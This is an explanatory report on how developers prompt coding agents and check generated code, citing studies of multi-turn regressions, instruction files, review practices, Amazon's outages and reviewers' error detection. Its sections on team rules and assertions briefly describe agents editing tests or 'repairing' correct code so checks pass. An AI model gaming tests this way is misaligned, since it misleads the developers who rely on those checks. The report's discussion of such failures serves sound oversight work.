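Spreading a task over several messages can even help. In *FronTalk* (2026), which covers building web pages, GPT-4o did better over several messages, but Qwen3-Coder did better with a single one. Working in steps makes each step simpler, which can compensate for what the model forgets.

The best evidence on recent models comes from Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Journey*. They built 30 long programming tasks with 594 steps in all and tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A language model again played the user, but in four roles drawn from records of real sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. On average, the models' code passed these shares of the tests for the requested features:

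| Simulated user | Tests passed at the end |
|---|---|
| Software architect | 78.5% |
| New developer | 35.6% |
| Product manager | 30.5% |
| Non-coder | 23.0% |

The tasks were the same in every row, and Claude Opus 5 reached 93.6% with the architect, so the models were able to do most of the work. Deng and colleagues also gave 11 of the models all the requirements in one message, and each scored lower than with the architect but higher than with any of the other three users. A conversation with an expert can therefore produce better results than a complete specification, probably because the expert corrects mistakes. The simulated users could run the tests before replying, so the architect's advice was better informed than that of most real reviewers. However, a separate check rejected messages that gave away the answers.

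### Losing what already worked

The `Yield` methods are an example of a regression, a change that breaks something that worked before. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write 542 small Python functions and then make seven changes to each. The changes included checking for invalid input, accepting numbers written as text, storing results for reuse and finding a faster method. The researchers reran the original tests after every change. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the functions passed fewer of these tests at the end than at the beginning. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 72.4%.

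Most losses came early, when the model added input checks or support for new kinds of input. In a sample of 384 failures, 55.7% arose because new code conflicted with old code, and only 21.1% because the model had lost track of an earlier requirement. The most common conflict was an input check that was too strict. In the shop, a request to "reject invalid input" could lead the model to add a check that rejects every list with a missing rating, although the function had handled such lists before.

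All six models are older than the ones developers mostly use now. In tests by Deng and colleagues, the strongest models preserved about 96% of existing behaviour. All 13 models passed more of the tests for new features at the end of a session than when the user first accepted the work, so they repaired more than they broke.

### Rewording without feedback

Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2025), in *What Needs Attention?*, surveyed 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft about their trust in generative AI. The tools' ability to stay aligned with the developer's goals most needed improvement. It strongly influenced trust, and developers rated it poorly.

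In written comments, the developers described the effort behind these ratings. They had to phrase and rephrase their requests by unsystematic trial and error. If a task involved technical details or rules specific to their field, they had to spell out far more than seemed necessary. Some found this so laborious that they accepted code that fell short of what they wanted. The survey dates from early 2024, and the burden has probably become lighter because newer tools find much of the context themselves. We can't tell from the comments how common each complaint was.

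Developers can't tell from a chat window which change of wording helped. In a survey of 116 developers in Bangladesh, reported in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026), 88.8% said they varied their wording without knowing what works. The randomness of the models makes this almost unavoidable. If a prompt succeeds half the time, resending it unchanged after a failure has a 50% chance of working. A developer who adds "think carefully" before resending it will credit those words for a success, even if they had no effect. Reliably establishing that a new wording raises the success rate from 50% to 70% would take more than 90 runs of each version, which is impractical for a function needed the same day.

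Adding a missing requirement to a prompt, unlike rewording it, gives the developer something specific to check. A developer who adds "keep the newest record" can see whether the function does so.

### Asking before writing

The model could ask about the missing details before it writes any code. One technique has the model write several programs for the same request and compare their behaviour. If the programs differ, as functions A, B and C do, the model asks the user a question that would decide between them. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini on deliberately ambiguous Python tasks. A second model, which knew the intended program, answered the questions. The success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, but stayed well below the rate for the same tasks with their original, complete descriptions.

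The method itself causes part of the shortfall, because the model asks no questions when all the programs behave the same way, even if they share a wrong assumption. Dai and colleagues found the same weakness in choosing the most common answer.

Models also differ in how they ask. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, reports that GPT5-Coder often put several important questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask them one after another. In the *SWE-Journey* sessions, Claude Opus 5 asked the user something in 55% of its messages and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 19%. The two models passed similar shares of the tests for new features, 52.2% and 51.5%, although Deng and colleagues credit frequent questions with better results. The number of questions evidently matters less than whether they concern the right things and whether the user can answer them. A non-coder may not know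 what to say when a model asks how to identify a duplicate record.

### Plans, examples and tests

A developer can also write a plan or specification first, or have the model draft one and correct it before any code is written. The evidence for this is good but indirect. Models did far better with a complete list of requirements than with the same requirements in instalments, and in *SWE-Journey* the complete list led to better results than three of the four kinds of user. But a plan contains only the requirements that somebody thought of. The shop's developer would probably have planned to "keep the newest record" and still have forgotten the household that shares one email address.

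Yuan and colleagues therefore put the description after the code:

1. The model writes a program.
2. A largely rule-based translator turns the program into structured English.
3. A model compares this description with the request and highlights lines that may not match what the user wanted.
4. The user accepts a suggested correction, keeps the line or explains what it should say, and the tool changes the code accordingly.
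5. Once the user has approved the description, automatic checks look for mistakes in the use of libraries and other technical details.

For function B, the user would read that the program keeps the first record for each email address, and could object without knowing any Python. Across two benchmarks, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. This was better than a method that asks questions before writing the code and another that asks the user to approve tests. Yuan and colleagues point out that questions about the request cannot catch mistakes the model makes while writing the code.

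Examples are the easiest kind of specification to write. If the developer's first message had included Ana's three records and the one that should remain, it would have excluded functions A and B without any explanation of emails or capital letters. But an example covers only the cases it contains, so the household would need its own example.

Tests let the computer check such examples after every change. Ma and colleagues ran the earlier tests on each new version, and if it passed fewer than the previous one, they gave the model the last working version and let it try once more. This raised the final pass rate from 75.8% to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 31.6% to 47.3% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Of the remedies they tried, only this one consistently helped all six models; repeating the earlier requirements in every message did not. The check and the final score used the same tests,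 so some improvement was almost guaranteed, but developers who keep their tests benefit in the same way.

### Starting again with a clean context

Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation if the current one has gone wrong. The developer can ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far", and then paste the summary into an empty chat.

Their experiments show why the empty chat matters. Over four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the details one at a time. When the simulated user repeated all of them in a final message, the score rose to 76.6. When the model received the same list without the preceding conversation, it scored 90.9. The old conversation, with its premature answers, thus lowered the score by about 14 points even though the last message contained everything the model needed. The developer should read the summary before using it,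 because it may list the model's assumptions as the developer's requirements.

Length alone can also make a prompt work less well. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result because it sells software that selects information for models, but the result agrees with the other evidence.

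Sometimes the fault lies in the software around the model. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, a problem they could not have fixed by rewording their prompts. Willison (2026) relays Anthropic's explanation that a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session, instead cleared it at every later message.

### Instruction files

A new conversation starts without the rules the developer explained in the old one. Many developers therefore keep these rules in an instruction file, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which a coding agent loads automatically. A skill file, `SKILL.md`, is similar but describes how to do a particular kind of task. The shop's file might include the rule that a missing rating means a comment without stars and must be left out of averages. That rule would have prevented the wrong average in this function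 and every later one.

Latif and colleagues watched 14 developers build an application and found that they had moved much of their planning into such files. Public marketplaces already list more than 100,000 skills, but few people check whether the files are any good. Latif and colleagues describe the first systematic study of their quality, which examined 238 real skill files. The researchers collected 26 recommended practices from 29 sources and counted every departure from them as a defect, or "skill smell". Over 99% of the files had at least one defect, and the average was 10.5 per file. Authors rarely corrected early defects.

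A standard that almost every file fails may be too strict, and departing from recommended practice does not necessarily make an agent work worse. The finding that few authors correct their files is more worrying, because an agent reads a bad rule in an instruction file at the start of every session, while a bad sentence in a chat affects only one conversation. If the shop starts recording a missing rating as zero and nobody updates the file, every agent on the project will begin with a false description of the data.

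## How do developers check generated code and text?

A coding agent's output needs checking even when its instruction file is accurate and up to date. The checks usually follow the same order. The developer runs the code, reads it, inspects it with automatic tools, tests it and confirms that the things it refers to exist. Then a colleague reviews the change, and the team tries it in an environment that resembles the live system. Each check misses errors that another can catch.

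### Running and reading

Running the code exposes errors that stop the program, but only for the inputs the developer tries. It therefore helps to include inputs likely to cause trouble, such as a missing value, a date in the wrong format, or an empty list, which can crash an averaging function.

Developers in the study by Latif and colleagues described several faults that caused no crash and remained in code that had worked in a demonstration. In one case, a fix had silently disabled the check on user input. The demonstration still looked fine because a program treats valid input the same way with or without such a check. In another case, the two halves of a web application no longer used the same format for the data they exchanged. Other developers found out-of-date packages.

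Generated code runs with the developer's own permissions, so it is safer to read any command that installs, deletes or uploads something before running it. Once the command has run, a malicious package may already have caused harm.

Reading the code catches behavior nobody asked for, like the alphabetical sorting of the poll options. One way to read closely is to follow a single input, such as a list with a missing rating, through the code by hand, but the reader still has to know what result the shop wants. Reading the diff, which shows the lines a change removes and adds, also helps because a feature the model deleted leaves no trace in the finished file.

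Reading is weak against wrong names that sound right, such as `selectRelevantChunks()`.

### Automatic inspection and tests

Type checkers and other static analysis tools check every line, including branches that nobody has run, which matters most in Python. Security tools also search for known dangerous patterns. One with a rule about unsafe YAML loaders could have flagged Kimi K3's archive importer. These tools miss code that breaks the shop's own rules and values that are wrong but have the right type.

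Tests are best at catching regressions, because a computer can rerun them all after every change. They miss whatever nobody thought to test, and if a test's expected result is wrong, incorrect code can pass it. A developer can check a new test, as Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark does, by running it on the code from before the fix, where it should fail.

### Confirming that things exist

Generated code and text contain many references to packages, file paths, checksums, web addresses and database fields, and each kind needs a different lookup. For a package, the developer opens its page in the registry and, because of slopsquatting, also checks who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether it links to source code. For a checksum, the developer downloads the file from its official site, recomputes the value and compares it with the publisher's. For a database field, the developer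 checks the table's definition.

Many teams also keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and checksum of every package in use. Installing from this file will reject an altered package, but it will still install a bad one that somebody added to the list.

Developers also need to check generated documentation and answers. They can run the examples in a generated guide and look in an answer's source for the passage that supports it. An automatic check that the links work does not replace reading the sources.

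### A colleague and a realistic trial

In code review, a colleague may know things that are in neither the code nor the request, such as what a missing rating means or that the project already has a component for the job. Review depends on the colleague's attention, and how often reviewers catch errors is a question for experiments. Review also depends on an author who can answer questions. One developer told Latif and colleagues about pushing AI-written code in the first month at a job and then being unable to explain its structure to the reviewer. The code worked, but the developer had to go back and learn how it worked.

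Before release, many teams install a change on a staging system, a copy of the live system where a failure harms no customers. There they can test the parts of a program together, with real settings and realistic amounts of data. This can reveal that two services use different formats for the same data, or that a search that is quick on ten products takes a minute on a million. Staging trials seldom include rare events or attacks, and they miss a wrong number if nobody compares it with the right one.

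### What developers report doing

For their study of November 2026, Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers. About 80% used AI assistants several times a day. The researchers asked how they validated generated code, and respondents could choose several answers:

| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Running the code and looking at the output | 73.3% |
| Tracing the logic mentally | 66.4% |
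| Unit tests (tests of single functions or small parts) | 26.7% |
| Review by a colleague | 20.7% |

The two most common practices leave nothing behind that a computer could repeat after the next change.

Of the respondents, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of generated code before running it, 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. About one in ten developers with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with half of those with eight years or more, though the more experienced group had only 41 people.

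In a survey by Latif and colleagues, all but one of the 116 respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug. Nearly all programmers could say the same about code written by colleagues, so the figure doesn't show that AI code is worse. The differences between respondents are more informative. Those who read code more carefully tended to accept buggy code less often, with a rank correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means two answers are unrelated. They also tended to accept code less because it "looks right" (−0.68).

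These are correlations between people's answers about themselves. A conscientious person may read more carefully and do everything else more carefully too, and people who think of themselves as careful may forget their lapses. Latif and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. The respondents came from the researchers' networks and from Facebook groups in one country, so the percentages may not hold for developers everywhere.

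The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own tools, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. Three read every generated file before running anything. Two checked almost entirely by looking at the app on screen, and one of them later could not find a small bug in the finished code. Partway through, the researchers asked each developer to explain, fix or change part of the program. Those who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Two developers who had typed almost nothing were as quick as the first group, because their teams' skill files had made the agent use a structure they already knew.

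Developers sometimes skipped checks for reasons that had little to do with trust. One accepted code he doubted because he didn't want to waste the tokens he had paid for, and planned to fix any bug later. A survey respondent merged a change after skimming it because the model had supplied a tidy summary of the unusual cases the change supposedly handled: "The confident tone did the reviewing for me". The second case is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves.

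### What the Stack Overflow survey can and cannot show

A much larger survey covers attitudes to checking, though not the practices themselves. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses from 169 countries over seven weeks. Stack Overflow recruits these volunteers mainly through its own website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data. Fewer than half of the respondents, 14,304, answered the question of how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work:

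| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 trust figures aren't comparable, because the two surveys asked different questions. The 2025 survey asked whether respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output, and 46% did not (Stack Overflow, 2025). For 2026, Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and gets 87%, which it calls a huge increase from 31% the year before. Someone who believes that AI is often wrong, and therefore uses it only where mistakes are easy to spot, counts as trusting in 2026 but would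 probably have counted as distrustful in 2025.

ADTmag (2026) quotes two figures for trust in 2025, 29% and 33%, both from Stack Overflow's own publications. The participants also changed, with over 49,000 responses in 2025 and about 31,000 in 2026. Trust may have risen, since models have improved a great deal, but these two surveys can't establish that it did.

In 2025, the most common complaint, named by 66% of respondents, was solutions that are "almost right, but not quite." A quick run of the code tends to miss the errors in such solutions.

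In the 2026 survey, 93% of 13,945 respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources (52.1% chose "very important", 26.5% "important" and 14.0% "somewhat important"). Stack Overflow presents this result as showing how AI users verify answers. But the question only covered how much people value sources, and developers can value sources without opening them. Stack Overflow also sells its archive of answers to AI companies, so it has an interest in attribution.

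### How checking changes when a model writes the code

A laboratory study can record what people do instead of relying on their memory, as surveys do. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) observed 20 students as they each solved four Python tasks. The students had GitHub Copilot's chat, running GPT-4.1, for two of the tasks and no help for the other two.

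Without Copilot, the students checked their code as they wrote it. One tested each part of the program on examples before starting the next. Another constantly printed intermediate results to avoid debugging everything at once. With Copilot, they checked less often, and each check took longer. Sixteen students left most of the writing to the model, and 11 of them read the result to see whether it followed the approach they had in mind. The four who wrote the code themselves used the model to suggest test cases they might have overlooked.

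The differences in the number and length of checks were not statistically significant, so the pattern rests mainly on observation and interviews. It is still plausible, because people who write a program line by line have more natural points at which to try it than people who receive it all at once. The assisted solutions were also longer, averaging 75 lines against 46 for the unassisted ones, so there was more to read.

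Copilot improved the students' results. Two experts rated 32 of the 40 solutions written with Copilot as correct in their basic idea, compared with 18 of the 40 written without it. Of the solutions written with Copilot, 35 ran without errors, so at least three ran but were not rated correct. The students used an older model on short tasks without web access, so a professional supervising a current agent will work rather differently.

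### Rules that teams set

Many team rules bring back the small steps a developer takes when writing code by hand. The simplest is to keep each change small, so that a reviewer can read all of it and a failing test points to a few lines. Agents don't necessarily do this by themselves, and Claude Code's pull requests in Kraishan's comparison were large. Some developers in the Bangladeshi study split the plan into phases and made the agent wait for approval after each one. One described giving every feature its own branch (a separate copy of the project's code), where the agent writes the code, runs unit tests and opens a pull request, and the developer tries the feature by hand before merging it.

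Another rule is to write the tests first, so that the expected values come from the request, because there is no code yet to copy them from. The agent must also not edit those tests, since it could otherwise make a failing test pass by changing the expected value.

Teams and individual developers also keep some work away from the model. The Bangladeshi developers most often kept project setup, authentication (the code that establishes who a user is), data models and database table design for themselves. One set up his projects by hand because Claude sometimes chose package versions that were outdated or didn't exist. Another wrote the whole server side himself and used AI only for the user interface. Latif and colleagues consider this sensible because a bad package choice is easy to prevent but takes much more effort to deal with if discovered later. The developers disagreed about which work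 to keep. One with over 14 years of experience thought AI was best suited to setting up a project's folders, but then spent longer rearranging them than others had spent creating theirs by hand.

Open-source projects often receive changes from strangers, so they also need rules about disclosure. The Linux kernel requires contributors to tag AI-assisted changes, so reviewers know to look up the names in the code and question its assumptions, and maintainers can find the code later. The Rust project bans "vibecoded" contributions, which spares volunteers from reviewing code that its author has not read. Both rules depend on contributors' honesty, because nobody can reliably tell whether a model wrote a short piece of code.

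### Reviewing code that has no author to ask

Developers reviewing a colleague's code know roughly how experienced the colleague is and which parts of the project the colleague tends to rush, and they can ask about anything that looks odd. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that reviewers lose all of this when a model wrote the code. A model also presents a risky database change as confidently as a routine one. Reviewers must then either read every line with equal suspicion, which becomes impractical for thousands of lines, or guess where to look.

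Reviewers lack what JetBrains calls trust calibration, the ability to spend effort on each part of a change in proportion to its risk. The study behind the framework, *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), developed a review tool design in workshops with 17 practitioners. The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then moves to individual files and finally to single pieces of code. At each level, the tool breaks the change into chunks and marks the estimated risk of each file and line.

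In a survey of 43 software professionals who assessed a prototype, 63% expected it to reduce the effort of review, and 52% expected it to reduce the effort of judging what they could trust. Nobody has yet measured whether reviewers find more errors with it. The prototype's usefulness depends heavily on where its risk marks come from. A model's probabilities are a poor guide to which lines are wrong, and a mistaken "low risk" mark would steer the reviewer away from a line that needs attention.

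The framework is a guide for people who build review tools, including JetBrains, and teams can't simply adopt it as a written standard for their reviews. But reviewers can easily follow its order of reading by asking which files a change should have touched before looking at any of them.

### Amazon's outages

Two episodes at Amazon show why such rules matter and how hard it is for outsiders to find out what went wrong. The first involved AWS, its cloud computing business. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees using Kiro and Amazon Q, two of Amazon's AI coding tools, had triggered at least two outages. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* adds that internal users of Kiro had not always had a colleague review its output.

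Amazon disputed this account. It said a brief interruption in December 2025 had affected only one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed user error in setting a role's access permissions, and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or none. It also said the second outage never happened. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

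The second episode affected Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, when four serious incidents occurred in one week. One of them kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Senior engineers must reportedly approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026).

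NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review a change and record it in an approval tool, and an automated system checked it against Amazon's reliability rules. According to the documents, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March in which Amazon Q played a part, and 6.3 million orders on 5 March after somebody released a change without the formal approval process.

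Amazon responded that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that "the cause was unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

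The denial contradicts the reported sign-off rule, but not necessarily the reset, which covered all changes to the critical systems, however engineers had produced them. Journalists have seen the internal documents but the public has not, and Amazon sells the tools in question, so neither account is enough to establish how large a part AI played. Even in Amazon's version, an engineer acted on an AI tool's answer without finding out that it was based on an outdated wiki page. Testing the code would not have helped, but checking the page's date might have.

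### One generated change, checked step by step

Suppose the online shop wants to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet file. A developer asks an agent for this, and the agent writes the following code:

```python
@app.get("/orders/export")
def export_orders():
    customer = request.args["customer"]
    # Totals are in euros (see wiki page "Order data")
    lines = ["order,date,total"]
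    for order in fetch_orders(customer, limit=100):
        lines.append(f"{order.id},{order.date},{order.total}")
    return "\n".join(lines)
```

The first line connects the function to a web address. If someone opens `/orders/export?customer=7`, the function fetches customer 7's orders and returns one line of text for each. The agent also wrote some sample orders and a test, which passes.

1. Before looking at the code, the developer writes down what the file should contain: all of the customer's own orders, with the amounts the customer paid.

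2. The developer logs in as customer 7 and downloads the file. It lists three orders, for 20, 35 and 12 euros. This looks sensible, but the agent invented these orders together with the code.

3. Reading the diff, the developer notices that the customer's number comes from the web address. Changing the 7 to an 8 produces somebody else's orders. The developer also stops at `limit=100`, which nobody asked for. The agent probably copied it from the page that shows orders a hundred at a time. The developer tells the agent to take the customer's identity from the login and to fetch every order, then reads the new diff.

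4. The type checker and the security scanner report nothing about either version. They have no rule about whose orders a customer may see.

5. The agent's test expects a total of 20 because the agent's sample order has a total of 20. The developer writes two more tests. One logs in as customer 7, asks for customer 8's file and fails if any of customer 8's orders appear. The other creates 101 orders and counts the lines. Both tests fail on the first version of the code, as they should, and pass on the second.

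6. The comment refers to a wiki page, so the developer opens it. The page exists and does say that totals are in euros, but nobody has edited it for three years. The definition of the database table says that totals are in cents. A real customer who had paid 20 euros would have seen 2000. The developer corrects the code, the comment and the sample orders, and asks a colleague to update the wiki.

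7. In the pull request, the developer states that an agent wrote the first version and lists the checks so far. The reviewer, who used to work in customer support, asks about cancelled orders. These stay in the database, but the shop's order page hides them. Neither the request nor the developer's own notes had mentioned them, and the team decides to leave them out.

8. On the staging system, which holds realistic data, a colleague whose computer has German settings opens the file. Every row lands in a single column, because the spreadsheet program expects semicolons between the values. The developer had only opened the file on a computer with English settings.

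The developer adds a choice of format, and the shop first offers the download to one customer in twenty so that any remaining mistake affects fewer people.

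## How well do people catch the errors?

Every check in the invented order download caught the error it was meant to catch, but real developers are less reliable. Surveys of their habits can't show how often they miss errors. Researchers can measure this by giving people code with known errors and counting how often they notice them.

### Right and wrong assertions

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. Tests use assertions to compare a result with the expected one, so an assertion often serves as the test oracle. Some researchers propose that developers review generated assertions instead of generated code, because a one-line condition is much shorter than the function it describes. This only works if developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

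Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could judge assertions written by a language model. In an online survey, each participant judged ten assertions. For each one, they saw a description of a function and its code, which they could take to be correct. They then decided whether the assertion described the function correctly and said how confident they were. The 26 functions came from the problems in the Codex evaluation, and each had one correct assertion and one that would reject at least one correct result.

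The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

The largest gap concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. With shorter names, the wrong assertion looks like this:

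```python
assert result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The last condition doesn't remove repeats, though it seems to, because it counts how often a value occurs in the result, not in `a`. When `a` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `b` is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`, but the right-hand side keeps both ones and comes to `[1, 1]`, so the assertion rejects a correct answer. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion judged it wrong, while 92% of those who saw the function's correct assertion judged it right.

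Participants who recognised a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. On correct assertions, participants spent about the same time whether or not they judged them correctly.

Kaufman and Murali had predicted that plain English explanations would help. Some items came with an explanation that matched the assertion exactly, some with one that was too strict, too loose (leaving out part of the condition) or wrong, and some with none. Even the exact explanations brought no significant improvement over none. The loose ones raised average confidence from 3.99 to 4.25. Accuracy was 54.3% with loose explanations and 62.7% with none, though that difference may be due to chance.

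The form of the assertion seemed to matter more. In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They did best when they could check each part of an assertion against the description and notice, for example, that it never required the numbers to be integers. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. They often tried an example that might break the assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Trying a list with a repeated element before forming an opinion would catch the error above.

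Half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong, which is surely more than a developer sees at work, and the functions were short. Older models wrote the assertions, so newer ones would make fewer mistakes, but that is little evidence of whether readers would notice the mistakes that remain.

### Why a wrong assertion does more damage than a wrong line

A correct assertion can expose a wrong line of code, but a developer has to find a wrong assertion without that help, because the code is judged against it. An agent that runs the assertion above against the correct function will see a failure as soon as `a` repeats an element that is also in `b`. It may then "repair" the function by leaving such elements out, since only an empty result satisfies the assertion for the two lists above. After that, correcting the function would make the test fail, as with the shop's test that expected 3.0.

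An assertion can also be too loose. Kaufman and Murali give the example of a function that returns true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The generated assertion checks the result only when the function returns true, so a function that always returned false would pass. Participants' ratings of how completely an assertion covered a function correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of planted bugs it could detect.

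### Beginners who read what the code should do

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, studied 32 students who had completed a single programming course. In each of five tasks, students read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs, then read generated code for that function and predicted what the code would actually return. Half of the code contained bugs, and the researchers reminded students that the code might be wrong.

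The students predicted all three outputs correctly in 59.3% of the tasks when they worked from the description, but in only 32.5% when they worked from the code. They did significantly worse when the code was buggy. One buggy function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list, but it reversed the words again at the end. A student who had just read the description could easily predict the intended output instead of the actual one.

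At some point, 29 of the 32 students gave the output that the description called for, although the code returned something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work. Unfamiliar Python also hindered more than half of the students, so the low score reflects inexperience as well as misplaced trust.

### Security holes

Security flaws are harder to catch, because the program still works in ordinary use. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of small programming tasks. All of them could search the web, and 33 could also use an assistant based on Codex.

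The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks that counted. On a task that added a student to a database, 36% of them left the program open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the group without the assistant. In this attack, someone types database commands into an ordinary input field. The groups were small, and when Perry and colleagues pooled all the tasks and allowed for the participants' backgrounds, the overall effect fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056). On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Participants who put more trust in the assistant tended to have the insecure solutions.

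Other experiments with early assistants gave mixed results. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites one study of 58 students in which critical flaws rose by at most 10%, and another of 25 participants that found an improvement on the harder of its problems. In the paper's own experiment, 44 professional Java developers each completed one security task with GitHub Copilot, which ran GPT-4o at the time, and a different one without any AI. All knew that the researchers would evaluate security.

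Copilot clearly helped the developers get a program working. On the harder task, which connected an application to a user's Google mail, 91% succeeded with it and 45% without it. But no solution was fully secure in either condition. On the easier task, all 44 developers omitted the check that the server's certificate belongs to the server they meant to reach. The developers mostly didn't know their solutions were insecure. In 88 attempts, they disagreed only 11 times with the statement that they had solved the task securely. The study found overconfidence with and without Copilot, but the tool had no significant effect on these self-assessments, so the study did not reproduce the extra overconfidence that Perry and colleagues saw.

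*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 coding sessions with AI tools, in which two participants caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that generated code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not look for security problems or were satisfied with code that had them.

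### Does an AI label put reviewers on guard?

These failures look like automation bias, but most of the experiments above can't show that they happened because the output came from a machine. People might have accepted the same wrong assertions from a colleague. To test this, researchers have to show people identical code with and without a label saying that AI was involved.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. Labels on some passages named a fictional AI tool and the prompt it had supposedly received, but people had written all of the code before October 2021. The researchers had planted faults in it.

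Reviewers looked longer at labelled code. The difference was negligible for simple passages but about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. Many reviewers said they had been more thorough, but the length of their eye jumps between resting points did not change. Short jumps indicate line-by-line reading and long ones indicate skimming, so the reviewers spent more time without reading more closely.

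In a larger experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each engineer, the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI use and whether the author was a newcomer or a principal engineer. Disclosing AI use changed neither the ratings of the code and its author nor the number of comments. Almost all the engineers used AI themselves, and some may have overlooked the disclosure.

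Engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it seemed to come from a newcomer. A generated change may therefore make a better impression if a senior engineer submits it, even when the code is no better.

Neither study measured how many planted faults the reviewers found. However, some of the Microsoft engineers left no comments, even on code with bugs, so the researchers required at least one comment for the rest of the study. Reviewers seem to be lenient with plausible code in general, and language models produce a great deal of it. The two experiments give little support to the idea that reviewers are lenient with code because a machine wrote it.

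### Why errors get past readers

Whoever writes a program chooses each line for a purpose, which a reader has to work out from the code before deciding whether it was the right one. In the study by Zi and colleagues, students understood the description but not the code in 55 of 160 tasks. Practitioners in the eye-tracking study also looked for the purpose, and fourteen of them used the prompt in the label, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. Some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. One asked the imaginary author whether a discrepancy between them was intended.

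A fluent explanation can make programmers feel that they have finished checking. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, loose explanations made programmers more confident but no more accurate. In Kabir and colleagues' study, programmers who overlooked wrong ChatGPT answers blamed the answers' logical tone. Text also draws readers' attention to whatever it mentions. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received model-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

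Attention is also hard to maintain when most changes are good. If one change in 50 is bad, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 98% of the time. A reviewer who handles five changes a day receives a bad one every two working weeks on average. If the reviewer catches half of them, about a month passes between catches.

Careful reading may not feel rewarding either. Suppose the reviewer judged changes as well as Kaufman and Murali's participants judged assertions, objecting to 26% of the good ones and 49% of the bad ones. In 50 changes that makes about 13 mistaken objections and half a justified one, or 26 false alarms for every real catch. (Reviewers would presumably object less often once they knew how rare errors were, but they would then miss more of them.)

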